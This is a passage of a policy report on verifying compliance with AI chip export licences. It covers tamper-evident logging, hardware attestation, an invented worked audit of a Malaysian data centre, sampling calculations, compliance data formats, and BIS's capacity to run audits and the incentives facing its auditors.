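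The people who administer the cluster should not be able to delete its logs, and the people who keep the logs should have no privileges on the cluster. To achieve this, each server forwards its log entries within seconds to a collector that someone else runs. An administrator with full control of a server can then stop it from sending more entries, but can't alter or delete those already sent. To test the separation, an auditor can compare the effective permissions on the two systems. If five of the 39 people who can reassign the chips can also delete files on the collector, the two roles are not separate in practice.

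Servers should number their log entries and send a short message every minute, even when there is nothing to log. If entry 4,118 is followed by entry 4,121, two entries are missing, and an hour without messages needs an explanation. Another department of the operator would be a weak custodian for the logs because it answers to the same chief executive as the department that runs the servers. An outside company is better, though probably not if the operator provides most of that company's revenue.

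### What a signed report from a chip establishes

The protections described so far would not have stopped the operator from writing 700 in the log on the day. Attestation can help, because a device's signed report about its own software can show which program was producing the log. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual vocabulary. The *attester* (here, the licensed H100) is the device that produces the evidence, the *verifier* (which can be an online service that Nvidia runs) judges the evidence, and the *relying party* (the auditor) uses the verdict to make a decision.

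1. As in a timing test, the auditor sends a new random number.
2. The chip collects hashes of its firmware and driver and signs them, with the random number, using its built-in key.
3. The verifier checks that the chip's certificate comes from the manufacturer and that the manufacturer hasn't cancelled it.
4. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values, which are the manufacturer's list of the hashes that approved software should produce.
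5. The verifier signs its result, and the auditor decides what follows from it.

The server needs its own report. In the arrangement Intel describes, an Intel service checks the server and Nvidia's service checks the GPU. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). A licensed cluster of older chips will therefore probably have to do without these reports.

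Nvidia describes its attestation as proof that a GPU is genuine and is running authentic Nvidia firmware. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists fields that include the driver and firmware versions and whether the measurements matched. For a server's report, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system), the hardware and firmware configuration, and other start-up events. None of these fields identifies a user, so a chip would give the same report whether the session belonged to Lion, the drug company or somebody with a stolen password.

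A chip can be genuine without being licensed. RFC 9334 gives the similar example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The auditor therefore needs a list that ties each licensed serial number to that chip's key, preferably a list that the manufacturer made before shipping.

The random number proves that the chip signed the report after the auditor asked for it, but the chip may have taken the measurements much earlier, when it started up. The software could also change a minute after the report. A yearly report is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the year.

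Attestation is more useful if it covers the program that writes the log. RFC 9334 describes a chain in which each layer of software measures the next before starting it. Permanent code in the machine measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the core of the operating system, and that core can measure an application. If the application is a session logger that the auditor has examined, an attestation report can show that this program was running, not an altered copy. The operator would then find it much harder to record 700 chips when the scheduler had allocated 900. But the logger records only the account and key used, so if Lion's engineer lends his key to a colleague in Hangzhou, even an approved logger will attribute the colleague's session to the engineer.

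In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that weakened some hardware attestation. Intel and AMD responded that the affected products are not designed to resist attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, and AMD said it planned no fix. These attacks matter in an export audit because the company under suspicion controls access to the servers, whereas a bank that rents servers from a cloud company it trusts may reasonably accept the risk. Birkholz and colleagues noted in 2023 that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust devices on its own premises but not devices that others own. An auditor who relies on attestation should therefore also want tamper-evident seals on the servers or cameras in the server hall.

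### Records that nobody wrote

A hash cannot reveal an entry that was never in the log. Birkholz and colleagues warn in RFC 9943 that those who make statements can refuse to register them, or register only some. The designers of the website certificate logs intended browsers to reject any certificate that is not in a log, so that the companies issuing certificates would have a strong reason to log them all. Similarly, a cluster's scheduler could start a job only after an outside log has returned a receipt. This rule would cover every job that goes through the scheduler, but not programs that an administrator starts by logging in to a server directly.

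To find work of that kind, the auditor has to look for its side effects. Suppose the cluster has 128 servers, but only 126 of them send logs. The simplest way to find the other two is to count the machines in the hall and check the count against the purchase records. If the operator has moved them to another room, the network switches may still show 128 connected machines. According to *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, Nvidia's newer network cards and switches can sign reports about their own firmware. The auditor can therefore at least check that such a switch is running the manufacturer's software before relying on its list.

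Power readings are useful only if the meter is close enough to the machines. Two of the 128 servers draw up to 20 kilowatts, less than 2 per cent of the cluster's maximum. A building's main meter also counts the power used for cooling, so extra cooling in a hot week could hide the two servers' draw. On a rack of four servers, the same 20 kilowatts is half the maximum load and easy to notice.

An unlogged session on a known machine is harder to find than an unlogged machine. A rack's power meter can expose the use of a server that the log shows as idle, but it reveals almost nothing if the server was already busy with another customer's work. In that case, whether network records reveal the session depends on how much data it moved. Carriers often record only a sample of the traffic, such as one packet in 1,000. At that rate, downloading a one-terabyte model would leave hundreds of thousands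 of samples, but a brief login of 300 packets would have about a three-in-four chance of leaving none.

Payment records can reveal a session missing from the logs if the customer paid for it. The auditor can ask Lion's accountants or the operator's bank for these records and compare them with the logged hours. This will not find free sessions or ones that Lion paid for through another company.

The auditor can also create test sessions under ordinary customer accounts and check whether they appear in the logs. If the logging system misses 10 per cent of sessions at random, there is about a 96 per cent chance that at least one of 30 test sessions will be missing. This works well for detecting faulty logging, but it can't detect an operator that omits only Lion's sessions, as a deliberate violator probably would.

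All of these comparisons assume that the companies supplying the records are not colluding. Lion and the operator both gain from hiding Lion's use, so a match between the operator's log and Lion's invoice is weak evidence. A rack meter run by a separate landlord is better, because the landlord would also have to collude for false figures to match. If the operator owns the building, it controls that meter too, and the auditor has only the electricity company's bill and the telecoms carrier's traffic records. The auditor could use those to detect a secret hall of 200 servers, but probably not just two servers. A government that wants to conceal the use may be able to direct the landlord, the carrier and the electricity company together, and matching records would then prove very little.

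Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their methods require some trust in the exporter or the chip owner, because those companies supply the documents. They argue that each method still makes evasion more expensive, and that these costs add up when a regulator combines several methods. I think this is right for commercial smugglers, who care about cost, but less convincing for states. Collusion also requires people to keep quiet. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, since a technician who has seen two unlisted servers can report them even if they appear in no log.

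### Answering the question without handing over customer data

Customers have good reasons to object, because the same records reveal a lot about their business. But BIS may need only the answer to a narrow question, such as whether restricted customers ever had more than 12,000,000 TPP between them.

The simplest way to protect the data is to let an independent auditor read the records under a confidentiality agreement and send BIS only the conclusion. This needs no new technology, though customers have to trust the auditor.

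Merkle trees can also limit how much of the log the auditor sees. The operator commits to the whole log by sending the auditor the tree's root, the auditor picks entries at random, and the operator reveals only those entries and their proofs. Crosby and Wallach extended the tree so that each entry carries labels, and the operator can return every entry with a given label and prove that none was left out. With a label for restricted customers, an auditor could see all of those customers' entries and no others. The proof would not show that the operator had attached the labels correctly, so the auditor would still have to check the ownership files. The same method lets an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others, which would help where privacy law limits how long it may keep personal data. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second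 on one processor core in 2009. That is about 150 million a day, far more than the scheduler of a 1,024-chip cluster is likely to produce.

A stronger method runs the check inside protected hardware. The operator loads its encrypted log, and the regulator its list of restricted companies, into a sealed environment on a server. A program that both sides have read calculates the peak TPP and outputs only "above" or "below". Attestation lets each side confirm that the agreed program ran. The program should also recalculate the log's root and compare it with the one the regulator already holds, because otherwise the operator could submit a doctored log. Given the physical attacks, the server should be on neutral premises rather than in the operator's hall.

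BIS and the operator must agree on the questions in advance. Otherwise, BIS could ask about any group of customers, adding and removing one company at a time to work out how much each uses. The licence should also state what the operator must reveal when the answer is "above", since that answer alone doesn't give BIS enough to investigate.

Cloud companies already sell servers with this kind of protection, and adding up chip allocations is a small job that doesn't need a GPU. The technology for a basic version exists in 2026, but no regulator appears to use it for export licences. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart discussed protected hardware for a related purpose, letting countries test each other's AI models. They doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against well-resourced states, and the attacks of 2025 gave their doubts more support.

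Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust the hardware. They let the operator prove mathematically that the totals in a committed log stay below a limit, without revealing the entries. Some digital currencies use such proofs to hide the amounts in a payment while showing that they balance. Proving a sum over a few thousand allocation records should be feasible with today's tools, but somebody would have to build and test a system for this purpose. Proving what the chips computed would be much harder, because a large training run involves so many calculations.

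Checks on the chips' work are further from routine use. Tamper-resistant processors would check each AI chip's work against the declared job. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips, but they also judged that the vast majority of the methods in their survey needed years of research before use. A regulator writing licence conditions now could reasonably require hourly roots and an outside log custodian, and try out a sealed calculation of total TPP at one or two willing sites.

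## Checking the records against licence terms, with a worked example

Even with tamper-evident logs, an auditor still has to compare the records with the licence. Licences are written in legal prose, so the auditor first has to turn each condition into a question they can answer from the records.

Real licences are confidential, so this example uses an invented licence, with invented companies and records. Most of the licence's conditions resemble ones BIS has published. It covers 2,048 H100-class chips in 256 servers, in Hall 2 of a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. "Restricted customers" are those that are headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is.

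1. All 2,048 chips stay in Hall 2 unless BIS approves a move.
2. Only the four customers listed in the licence, each with the ultimate parent listed there, may use the chips.
3. Nobody may hold host-level privileges or higher before passing a screening.
4. Users may connect only from Malaysia, Singapore or Japan, except on trips that the operator has approved in advance.
5. Restricted customers may never have more than 12,000,000 TPP between them, counting each chip as 15,832.
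6. The operator keeps the records needed to check the other conditions for five years after creating them.

Condition 5 counts restricted customers together and fixes the rating of a chip, both of which § 744.24 leaves open. These customers can have at most 757 chips in total.

### Turning conditions into tests

Condition 3 is ambiguous in ways that show up when someone tries to program it. The programmer has to know whether contractors count, and whether the screening must come before the grant of privileges or only before the first login. Each test needs a subject (the thing to check), a permitted set (the values that pass), a time period and a source record.

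| Condition | Subject | Permitted set | Period | Source record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Site | Each licensed chip | Hall 2 | Every day | Inventory, backed by signed replies from chips |
| 2. Customers | Each allocation of chips | The four listed pairs of customer and parent | Every moment | Scheduler records and company registries |
| 3. Administrators | Each person who can use host-level privileges or higher | People who passed a screening before the grant | From grant to removal | History of privileges and screening files |
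| 4. Connections | Each session | Three countries, or an approved trip | The whole session | Gateway log and travel approvals |
| 5. Capacity | All restricted customers together | 12,000,000 TPP or less | Every moment | Scheduler records and company registries |
| 6. Records | Each record source on each day | Present, and locked against deletion for five years | Every day so far | Log custodian's copy and storage settings |

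The time period is easy to get wrong. In Supplement No. 10, BIS barred some American companies from keeping more than half of their AI computing power outside the United States, "as measured on the reporting dates", which came twice a year. On a literal reading, a company could exceed the limit on the other 363 days and still comply. That may not matter much for installed chips, which are slow to move. But a limit on rented capacity would be almost useless if the auditor checked it only on two known dates, because an operator can change an allocation in minutes.

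The permitted set can also change. If the US government adds a country to Country Group D:5 in May, the test for April should still use the old list.

Condition 6 states when the five years begin, which Supplement No. 10 did not. Even so, an audit after six months can show only that no records are missing so far and that the storage system blocks early deletion, not that a record will still exist in year five.

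The auditor should write the tests before looking at the data and then try them on a planted violation. For example, they could add an allocation for an unlisted customer to a copy of the records and confirm that test 2 flags it.

### Joining five tables

The audit covers the licence's first six months, from 1 January to 30 June. The full records contain 1,200 accounts and about 52,000 sessions, so the tables below, starting with the chip inventory, show only the rows needed for this example.

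| Serial numbers | Servers | Location | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-0001 to H-0480 | 1 to 60 | Hall 2 | 480 |
| H-0481 to H-0864 | 61 to 108 | Hall 2 | 384 |
| H-0865 to H-1264 | 109 to 158 | Hall 2 | 400 |
| H-1265 to H-2024 | 159 to 253 | Hall 2 | 760 |
| H-2025 to H-2048 | 254 to 256 | Hall 2 | 24 |

The accounts table combines the account lists from every layer of the cluster with the dates in the screening files.

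| Account | Holder | Works for | Privilege | Granted | Screening passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-03 | Systems engineer | Operator | Host-level | 1 January | 4 December |
| A-17 | Support technician | Contractor | Host-level | 9 February | No record |
| A-41 | Robotics engineer | C2 | Submit jobs | 1 January | Not required |
| A-58 | Vehicle engineer | C4 | Submit jobs | 1 January | Not required |

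The operator's customer file has one row for each customer. The auditor traced the ownership again and had to give C2 a second row.

| Customer | Name | Ultimate parent's headquarters | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Rimba Energy | Kuala Lumpur | 1 January | 30 June |
| C2 | Orchid Robotics | Singapore | 1 January | 14 April |
| C2 | Orchid Robotics | Shenzhen | 15 April | 30 June |
| C3 | Harbour Games | Guangzhou | 1 January | 30 June |
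| C4 | Kitano Motors | Nagoya | 1 January | 30 June |

Three of the sessions are enough for the example.

| Session | Account | Date | Country | Login method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-0907 | A-17 | 11 February | Malaysia | Password |
| L-3312 | A-41 | 2 May | Singapore | Hardware key |
| L-3850 | A-58 | 20 May | Germany | Hardware key |

The allocations come from the scheduler.

| Allocation | Customer | Servers | From | To |
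|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | C1 | 1 to 60 | 1 January | 30 June |
| R-2 | C2 | 61 to 108 | 1 January | 30 June |
| R-3 | C3 | 109 to 158 | 1 January | 30 June |
| R-4 | C4 | 159 to 253 | 1 January | 30 June |

A program joins two tables by matching rows that share an identifier. Here, the server number connects chips to allocations, and the customer number connects allocations to parent companies. The account number connects each session to a person, and the "works for" column connects that person to a customer. Session L-3312 can therefore be traced through A-41 and C2 to a parent company in Shenzhen, although the only location in the session log is Singapore.

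An ordinary join keeps only rows that have a match in the other table, so it would drop servers 254 to 256, which have no allocation. The auditor should instead use a left join, which keeps every row of the first table and leaves a blank where the second has no match. The number of chips should still be 2,048 after each join. A higher number usually means that two allocations include the same server and the program has counted its chips twice.

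The program has to match records by date as well as by identifier. Allocation R-2 runs for all six months, but Orchid has two rows in the customer table, so the program has to split R-2 at 15 April. If it used only the newest ownership record, it would wrongly report a Chinese parent since January, and if it used only the record from sign-up, it would miss the takeover.

Most other problems are more mundane. One system may write a serial number as H-0481 and another as H0481. Some logs use Malaysian time and others use universal time, which is eight hours behind, so a session logged at 18:00 on 14 April in universal time may appear at 02:00 on 15 April in a log that uses Malaysian time. An auditor who doesn't correct these differences first may get hundreds of mismatches that have nothing to do with the licence.

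### Four findings

A mismatch is a breach if reliable records show something the licence doesn't permit, a false alarm if further records show that what happened was permitted, and an evidence gap if the records don't settle the matter. The operator needs a deadline for closing each gap, since otherwise it could be better off losing a record of a breach than producing it.

**The contractor's missing screening record** is an evidence gap for now. His account, A-17, received host-level privileges on 9 February, and he used them two days later. The staffing agency may have screened him in January and never sent the file to the operator. If the agency produces a genuine file dated before 9 February, condition 3 was met, though the operator should have held the file under condition 6. If he was not screened before that date, the operator breached condition 3 by granting the privileges, whether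 or not he used them.

The auditor should check that nobody wrote the file after the question arrived. A screening dated 20 January that refers to a sanctions list published in March cannot be from January. The agency's email to the operator, or a hash that an outside service received at the time, would be better evidence than the date typed on the form. The auditor also needs the record of session L-0907 to see what was done, because restarting a failed server is much less serious than copying a customer's model.

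**Orchid's change of parent** is a breach if the company documents confirm the date. Until 14 April, Harbour Games was the only restricted customer, with 400 chips, or 6,332,800 TPP. From 15 April, Orchid's 384 chips added 6,079,488 TPP, bringing the total to 784 chips and 12,412,288 TPP. This total exceeded the limit in condition 5 for 77 days. Orchid also no longer matched its entry in the licence, so the operator breached condition 2 as well.

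Nobody moved a chip, created an account or changed an allocation on 15 April. The operator may not have known about the takeover, which could affect the penalty, but conditions 2 and 5 as written do not depend on what it knew. The auditor needs the share register and the closing documents of the sale to establish when control passed, because a press release may announce a takeover months earlier. Taking back four of Orchid's servers would reduce the total to 752 chips and satisfy condition 5, but Orchid would still not meet condition 2 until BIS approved its new parent.

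The same facts might not trigger the licence requirement in § 744.24, because neither company reaches 12,000,000 if BIS counts each customer separately. However, the headquarters test for chip sales still applies to new shipments, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described no minimum quantity when it restated that test on 31 May. A supplier sending a few extra servers for Orchid in May should therefore not rely on the 12,000,000 figure.

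**The session from Germany** (L-3850) is a false alarm. The test correctly flagged it because Germany is not on the list. But the operator had approved a trip to Stuttgart for the holder of A-58 from 18 to 24 May, and the log custodian received that approval on 12 May. She logged in during those dates with her own hardware key. The auditor should also look for sessions from Japan under the same account that day. A login from Nagoya two hours earlier would mean two people were using the account or one of the locations was wrong.

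A program could clear such cases by itself if the travel approvals were added as a sixth table. The program would have to compare the account, the country and both dates, because matching on a general note such as "Kitano staff travel to Germany" would clear almost any access by Kitano staff from Germany.

**The 24 chips with no usage record** are another evidence gap. The inventory lists their servers, 254 to 256, in Hall 2, but the scheduler has no entry for them in six months, not even as idle. The servers could be spares, broken, used without the scheduler, or in another country.

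Ordinary failures might explain some of this. At the yearly replacement rate of 0.45 per cent that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 2,048 chips would have about five failures in six months. One failed chip can put an eight-chip server out of use, so three failures could idle all 24. But a six-month repair would be unusual, and the operator should have tickets for it.

To settle this, the auditor can go to the three servers, disconnect them from outside networks and have each chip sign a new random number. Missing chips would mean a breach of condition 1, unless the operator can show that they went for repair with BIS's approval. If the chips are there, the rack's power readings since January show whether the servers were running. Readings that stayed near zero would support the explanation that the servers were spares. If the readings show steady use, the auditor would need to find out whether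 the user was one of the four customers or someone else.

Even if Harbour Games had secretly used all 24 chips before 15 April, restricted customers would have had 424 chips, well below 757. This gap therefore can't hide a breach of the capacity limit in that period, though it could still hide an unlisted customer.

### How large a sample to check

A program can compare all 52,000 sessions with a list of countries in seconds, so there is no reason to sample them. Sampling is for checks that take human effort, such as opening a server or reading a screening file.

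Suppose a fraction *p* of the items are faulty. One random item is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random items are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one fault is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a fault rate of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the sample size n must satisfy 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.99 gives 298.07, so the auditor needs 299 items. For a fault rate of 5 per cent the auditor needs 59, and for 0.1 per cent, 2,995. The sample size is roughly three divided by the fault rate.

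The formula assumes a very large population. In the Johor hall, where 1 per cent is about 20 chips, checking about 284 different chips gives the same confidence. The difference is small, and 299 is a safe figure for an audit plan.

If 1 per cent or more of the chips were missing, a sample of 299 would very probably have revealed at least one missing chip. A clean sample does not show that every chip is present, because fifteen could still be elsewhere.

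The choice of chips to check also matters, because smugglers are more likely to take whole servers than single chips. Opening 38 randomly chosen servers and checking all eight chips in each would cover 304 chips with much less work than choosing chips individually. But if three of the 256 servers are missing, this sample has only about a 38 per cent chance of including one of them. Choosing 299 individual chips at random across the hall would raise that chance to about 98 per cent, because the sample would reach far more servers.

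A rule or licence that requires sampling should therefore state the fault rate, the confidence level and the unit. The January 2026 BIS rule on H200-class chips lets the testing laboratory choose a "representative sampling" of each batch but does not specify a sample size. Given identical batches, one laboratory could test 10 chips and another 300, and both could reasonably say they had complied.

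Sampling also fails when a single fault can do serious harm. An unapproved administrator, for example, may be able to reassign all 2,048 chips, so overlooking one is more serious than overlooking one missing chip. If one of the 1,200 accounts belongs to such an administrator, a random sample of 299 accounts has a 25 per cent chance of including it. The auditor would have to check 1,140 accounts to raise that chance to 95 per cent, so it makes more sense to check all 1,200.

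The check has to cover every account on every list, including the separate list on each of the 256 servers' management controllers. If the hidden account exists on only one controller, an auditor who exports 60 of those lists has a 23 per cent chance of finding it. A short script can export all 256. The auditor then works out each account's effective permissions and checks everyone who has dangerous ones against the screening files. Only the mismatches need human attention.

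### Terms that a program cannot decide

All six invented conditions depend on facts that somebody can look up, partly because they were invented for this purpose. Only some of BIS's published terms depend on such facts.

The January 2026 certification contains some terms that a program could test easily. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may be no more than half the TPP of the same product shipped to US customers by the time of the application. If 400,000 chips of one model have shipped to US customers, the limit is 200,000. The arithmetic is trivial, but reliable shipment figures are difficult to get.

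The same certification requires the applicant to show that the United States has enough supply that the exports won't delay any existing or new American order, "taking into account normal lead times". A program can list orders and delivery dates, but it can't decide what lead time is normal during a shortage, or whether an order that arrives next month would have been late anyway.

Supplement No. 10 also mixed criteria that can be checked directly with criteria that require judgment. An auditor can see whether the server room has windows, and can time a guard drill to test a 15-minute response. But reasonable officials could read the same file and disagree about whether a company had a "credible plan" or whether its managers or owners raised "counterintelligence concerns".

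"Rigorous" KYC, which BIS expects of the receiving company in the preamble to the January rule, falls somewhere in between. An auditor can break it into factual checks, such as whether every customer has a file, whether staff traced ownership to the top using outside registries, and how soon they noticed a change of parent. The operator in the example would pass the first check and fail the last. How much weight each check gets is a matter of judgement. An operator with complete files and one missed takeover might count as rigorous, but probably not if the takeover was front-page news in Singapore.

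A fixed checklist makes results more consistent between auditors, but operators will do what is on it and perhaps little else. It would be better to treat the checklist as a minimum and have the auditor write a short, reasoned opinion on the rest.

An exporter's knowledge is even harder to establish. According to Morrison Foerster, § 744.24 applies when the party has "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. Suppose Orchid's finance director mentioned "our new owners in Shenzhen" in an email to a supplier's sales office on 22 April, and the supplier shipped replacement servers on 6 May. A search program can find the email and put it on a timeline with the shipment, but it can't show whether anybody read the email, or whether ignoring it was careless or deliberate.

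The email may matter even if the sales office never understood it, because the EAR defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability. Avellar and Grunewald note that red flags in a transaction create a duty to inquire. The auditor's job is to preserve the dated documents and establish who received them. BIS, and eventually perhaps a court, decides whether they amount to knowledge. An auditor who reports "the exporter knew" as a test result claims more than the evidence supports.

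### Machine-readable compliance

Much of the work in this example was typing a licence's terms and an operator's records into matching columns. Security auditors have the same problem, and NIST has developed a common format for it, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). The first full version came out in 2021.

OSCAL divides an audit into linked files. A catalogue lists the controls, and a profile selects some of them and fills in their blanks, such as how often to review accounts. A system security plan describes how one system meets each control. Other files contain the assessor's plan, the results and the list of problems still to fix. Every item has an identifier, so a program can trace a problem back to the requirement it concerns.

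The invented licence would fit this structure reasonably well. Condition 5 would be a catalogue entry with 12,000,000 as its parameter, and the Orchid finding would be a result that refers to that entry. But OSCAL only organises the documents, so somebody would still have to write a catalogue of export conditions, collect the session logs, and build the joins and tests.

FedRAMP, the US programme for approving government cloud services, shows how slow the change can be even with official backing. In July 2024, the White House budget office gave federal agencies two years to ensure their compliance software could read and write OSCAL or a successor. In March 2025, FedRAMP announced a redesign called 20x, in which cloud companies demonstrate a shorter list of security outcomes, through automated checks as far as possible, instead of describing hundreds of controls in prose. The first pilot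 covered low-impact services and accepted other machine-readable formats besides OSCAL. FedRAMP then extended the pilot to moderate-impact services and left for later the High level, which BIS had referred to in Supplement No. 10. In January 2026, it proposed that companies approved under the older process also supply machine-readable packages.

These reforms would help an export auditor mainly with condition 3 and parts of condition 6, because FedRAMP assesses whether a company controls accounts and keeps logs. Recording a customer's ultimate parent and adding up TPP are outside FedRAMP's purpose.

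Avellar and Grunewald propose something closer to what an export audit needs. Accredited auditors or screening platforms would produce KYC reports in a standard machine-readable format, and exporters would submit them to BIS. Besides the usual KYC information, each report would include a customer number, the facility's address, the licence number, and any red flags and how the exporter resolved them. BIS's system would then match the reports with licences and shipment records to find missing reports and reports for the wrong facility. Officials would review every high-risk report.

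These checks would catch a missing file but might miss an old one. Orchid's January report would pass because it has the right customer number, address and licence, even though it names the wrong parent company. To catch this, the layout would need an expiry date for each fact or a feed of ownership changes from company registries. The layout also includes an overall risk rating of low, medium or high. A program can read that rating, but it is somebody's opinion, and the exporter may have paid for it.

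Avellar and Grunewald also suggest using large language models to review documents. This could save a lot of time with contracts and registry extracts in several languages, especially when finding a parent company's name deep in a long document. The auditor should require a page reference for each extracted fact and check a sample against the originals, since a misread date would be used in the tests as if it were correct.

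BIS could make the matching easier without waiting for a new standard by attaching a data file to each licence. For the Johor site, the file would list 2,048 serial numbers, four customers and their parent companies, three countries and one capacity limit. The written conditions would remain legally binding, but each auditor would no longer have to interpret them afresh.

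## Who should audit, and how much evidence a regulator can reasonably require

The Johor example assumed an auditor who could read the scheduler's records, open the screening files and enter the hall. BIS could send its own officers, the exporter could check its customer, or a BIS-accredited outside firm could do the audit and report its findings. The operator could also connect its systems to a government display so that officials see changes as they happen.

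| Arrangement | Cost | Independence | Access | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS inspects | Public money and scarce staff time | High | Strong legal powers, but visits abroad need the host country's cooperation | Too few visits and too little follow-up |
| Exporter checks its customer | Low for the government | Low, because the exporter wants the next sale | Whatever the sales contract allows | The exporter doesn't look hard |
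| Accredited outside auditor | Small for a large site, heavy for a small one | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Whatever the licence and contract allow | The auditor goes easy on a paying client |
| Operator gives a continuous view | High to build, low for each check | Low, because the operator's systems produce the data | Constant, but only to what the operator connects | Nobody watches, or the data are false |

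### BIS's staff and its record of monitoring

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. That was about three quarters of the $303 million the agency requested in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). For 2027, BIS has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions. The 290 extra enforcement agents in that request would work inside the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, so they would add little to inspections in Malaysia. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would give BIS $414.2 million, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

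Earlier growth at BIS added almost no licensing positions. GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted 585 funded positions at BIS in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013 (*Export Controls*, 2025). More than half of the new positions went to an office that protects American communications networks from foreign suppliers. Licensing went from 217 positions to 218, while the number of applications it processed rose by half to about 38,000 a year. BIS last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016. GAO recommended a new one and Commerce agreed, but according to GAO, Commerce had no progress to report in May 2026.

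BIS made 1,509 end-use checks in 2023 across all the products it controls. Export control officers posted abroad make most of these checks, and BIS had 11 of them in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. According to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, one officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That territory includes four of the five countries where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of chip diversion.

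The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years. BIS's case system still listed 99 of them as open. Nobody had carried out 23 of these. The other 76 had missed BIS's deadlines, and half of those had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, specialists had not added a Chinese party to BIS's watch list after an unsatisfactory check. BIS's managers learned of the backlog only from the audit. A supervisor partly blamed the case system, which can't send reminders.

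The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) reviewed 157 checks related to Russia and Belarus. Of these, 111 lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit in the main case system. For seven, staff could find no supporting papers, not even the trip report. Before a visit, BIS's specialists try to get a copy of the licence with all its conditions, but BIS doesn't require them to, so an officer could inspect a licensed site without having read the licence.

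BIS replied that the inspector general had compared its checks with all American exports, most of which BIS does not regulate, and had ignored its limited staff. It also said that almost 20 per cent of the Russia and Belarus checks had ended with an unfavourable or unverified rating, so officers were finding problems. That is a fair defence of the targeting, but it does not explain the missing papers.

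GAO also reported that, according to the Defense Department, BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the reviewing departments had agreed on them. BIS acknowledged this for five, explaining that the conditions repeated the exporter's assurances or did not apply to the transaction. In 2023 it agreed to raise such cases with the other departments instead. An auditor should work from the licence as BIS issued it, because a condition in another department's file may not be in force.

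All of this evidence concerns export controls in general. None of these reports tested whether BIS can check an account list or calculate a customer's peak capacity, which takes different skills from finding a physical shipment. Staff losses may also have weakened BIS. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) refers to an "exodus of longtime BIS officials". *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (CBS News, 2026) reports that some former Commerce officials allege the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling.

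BIS also borrows staff from a trade promotion agency for some visits. In a report on firearms exports, GAO warned that the same official might introduce an American seller to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor. Government inspectors are usually, but not always, the most independent of the four options.

### What exporters can check

An exporter knows the hardware and can refuse the next shipment, which may worry an operator more than a letter from the US government. By Jensen Huang's account, Nvidia refused to ship to Megaspeed when it resisted inspections. But the exporter loses revenue every time it refuses. It also takes on legal risk under the EAR's knowledge standard if it finds a warning sign and ships anyway, so a careful search can cost it more money than a superficial one.

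Secretariat's *3rd Party Audit Tactics To Improve Export Control Compliance* (2025) reports a congressional subcommittee's finding that some chipmakers did not routinely audit their distributors. Exporters often rely instead on end-use certificates and letters of assurance. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that these are the customer's own statements, and that a customer who intends to evade the controls will not admit it.

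Exporters are still best placed to check a buyer before shipment, because nobody else has a relationship with it then. They should also write the regulator's access into the sales contract, because the operator has more reason to agree before it receives the chips.

### Outside auditors and who pays them

Erich Grunewald and Onni Aarne proposed in March 2026 that BIS accredit private, for-profit export auditors and require importers of certain goods to hire one, either as a licence condition or in return for an exemption from licensing. The auditor would submit a plan for BIS to approve, make random visits to data centres, count the servers and examine a few closely. The auditor would report evidence of violations to BIS, which could penalise an auditor for not carrying out its plan.

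Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. Grunewald also estimates that these inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' purchase price, and that BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme.

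Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so two million chips would take 1,680 visits, more than BIS now makes for all goods worldwide. That is a strong argument for using private firms. But the price works out at about $3,000 a visit, which seems low, although Grunewald treats it as an upper bound because competition should bring costs down. An auditor might count servers at a nearby site for that amount, but tracing ownership, reconstructing privileges and comparing power readings with the scheduler would cost far more.

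An importer that pays its own auditor can hire a more lenient one the next year, and there is good evidence that this kind of arrangement makes audits less reliable. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. Under the normal system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

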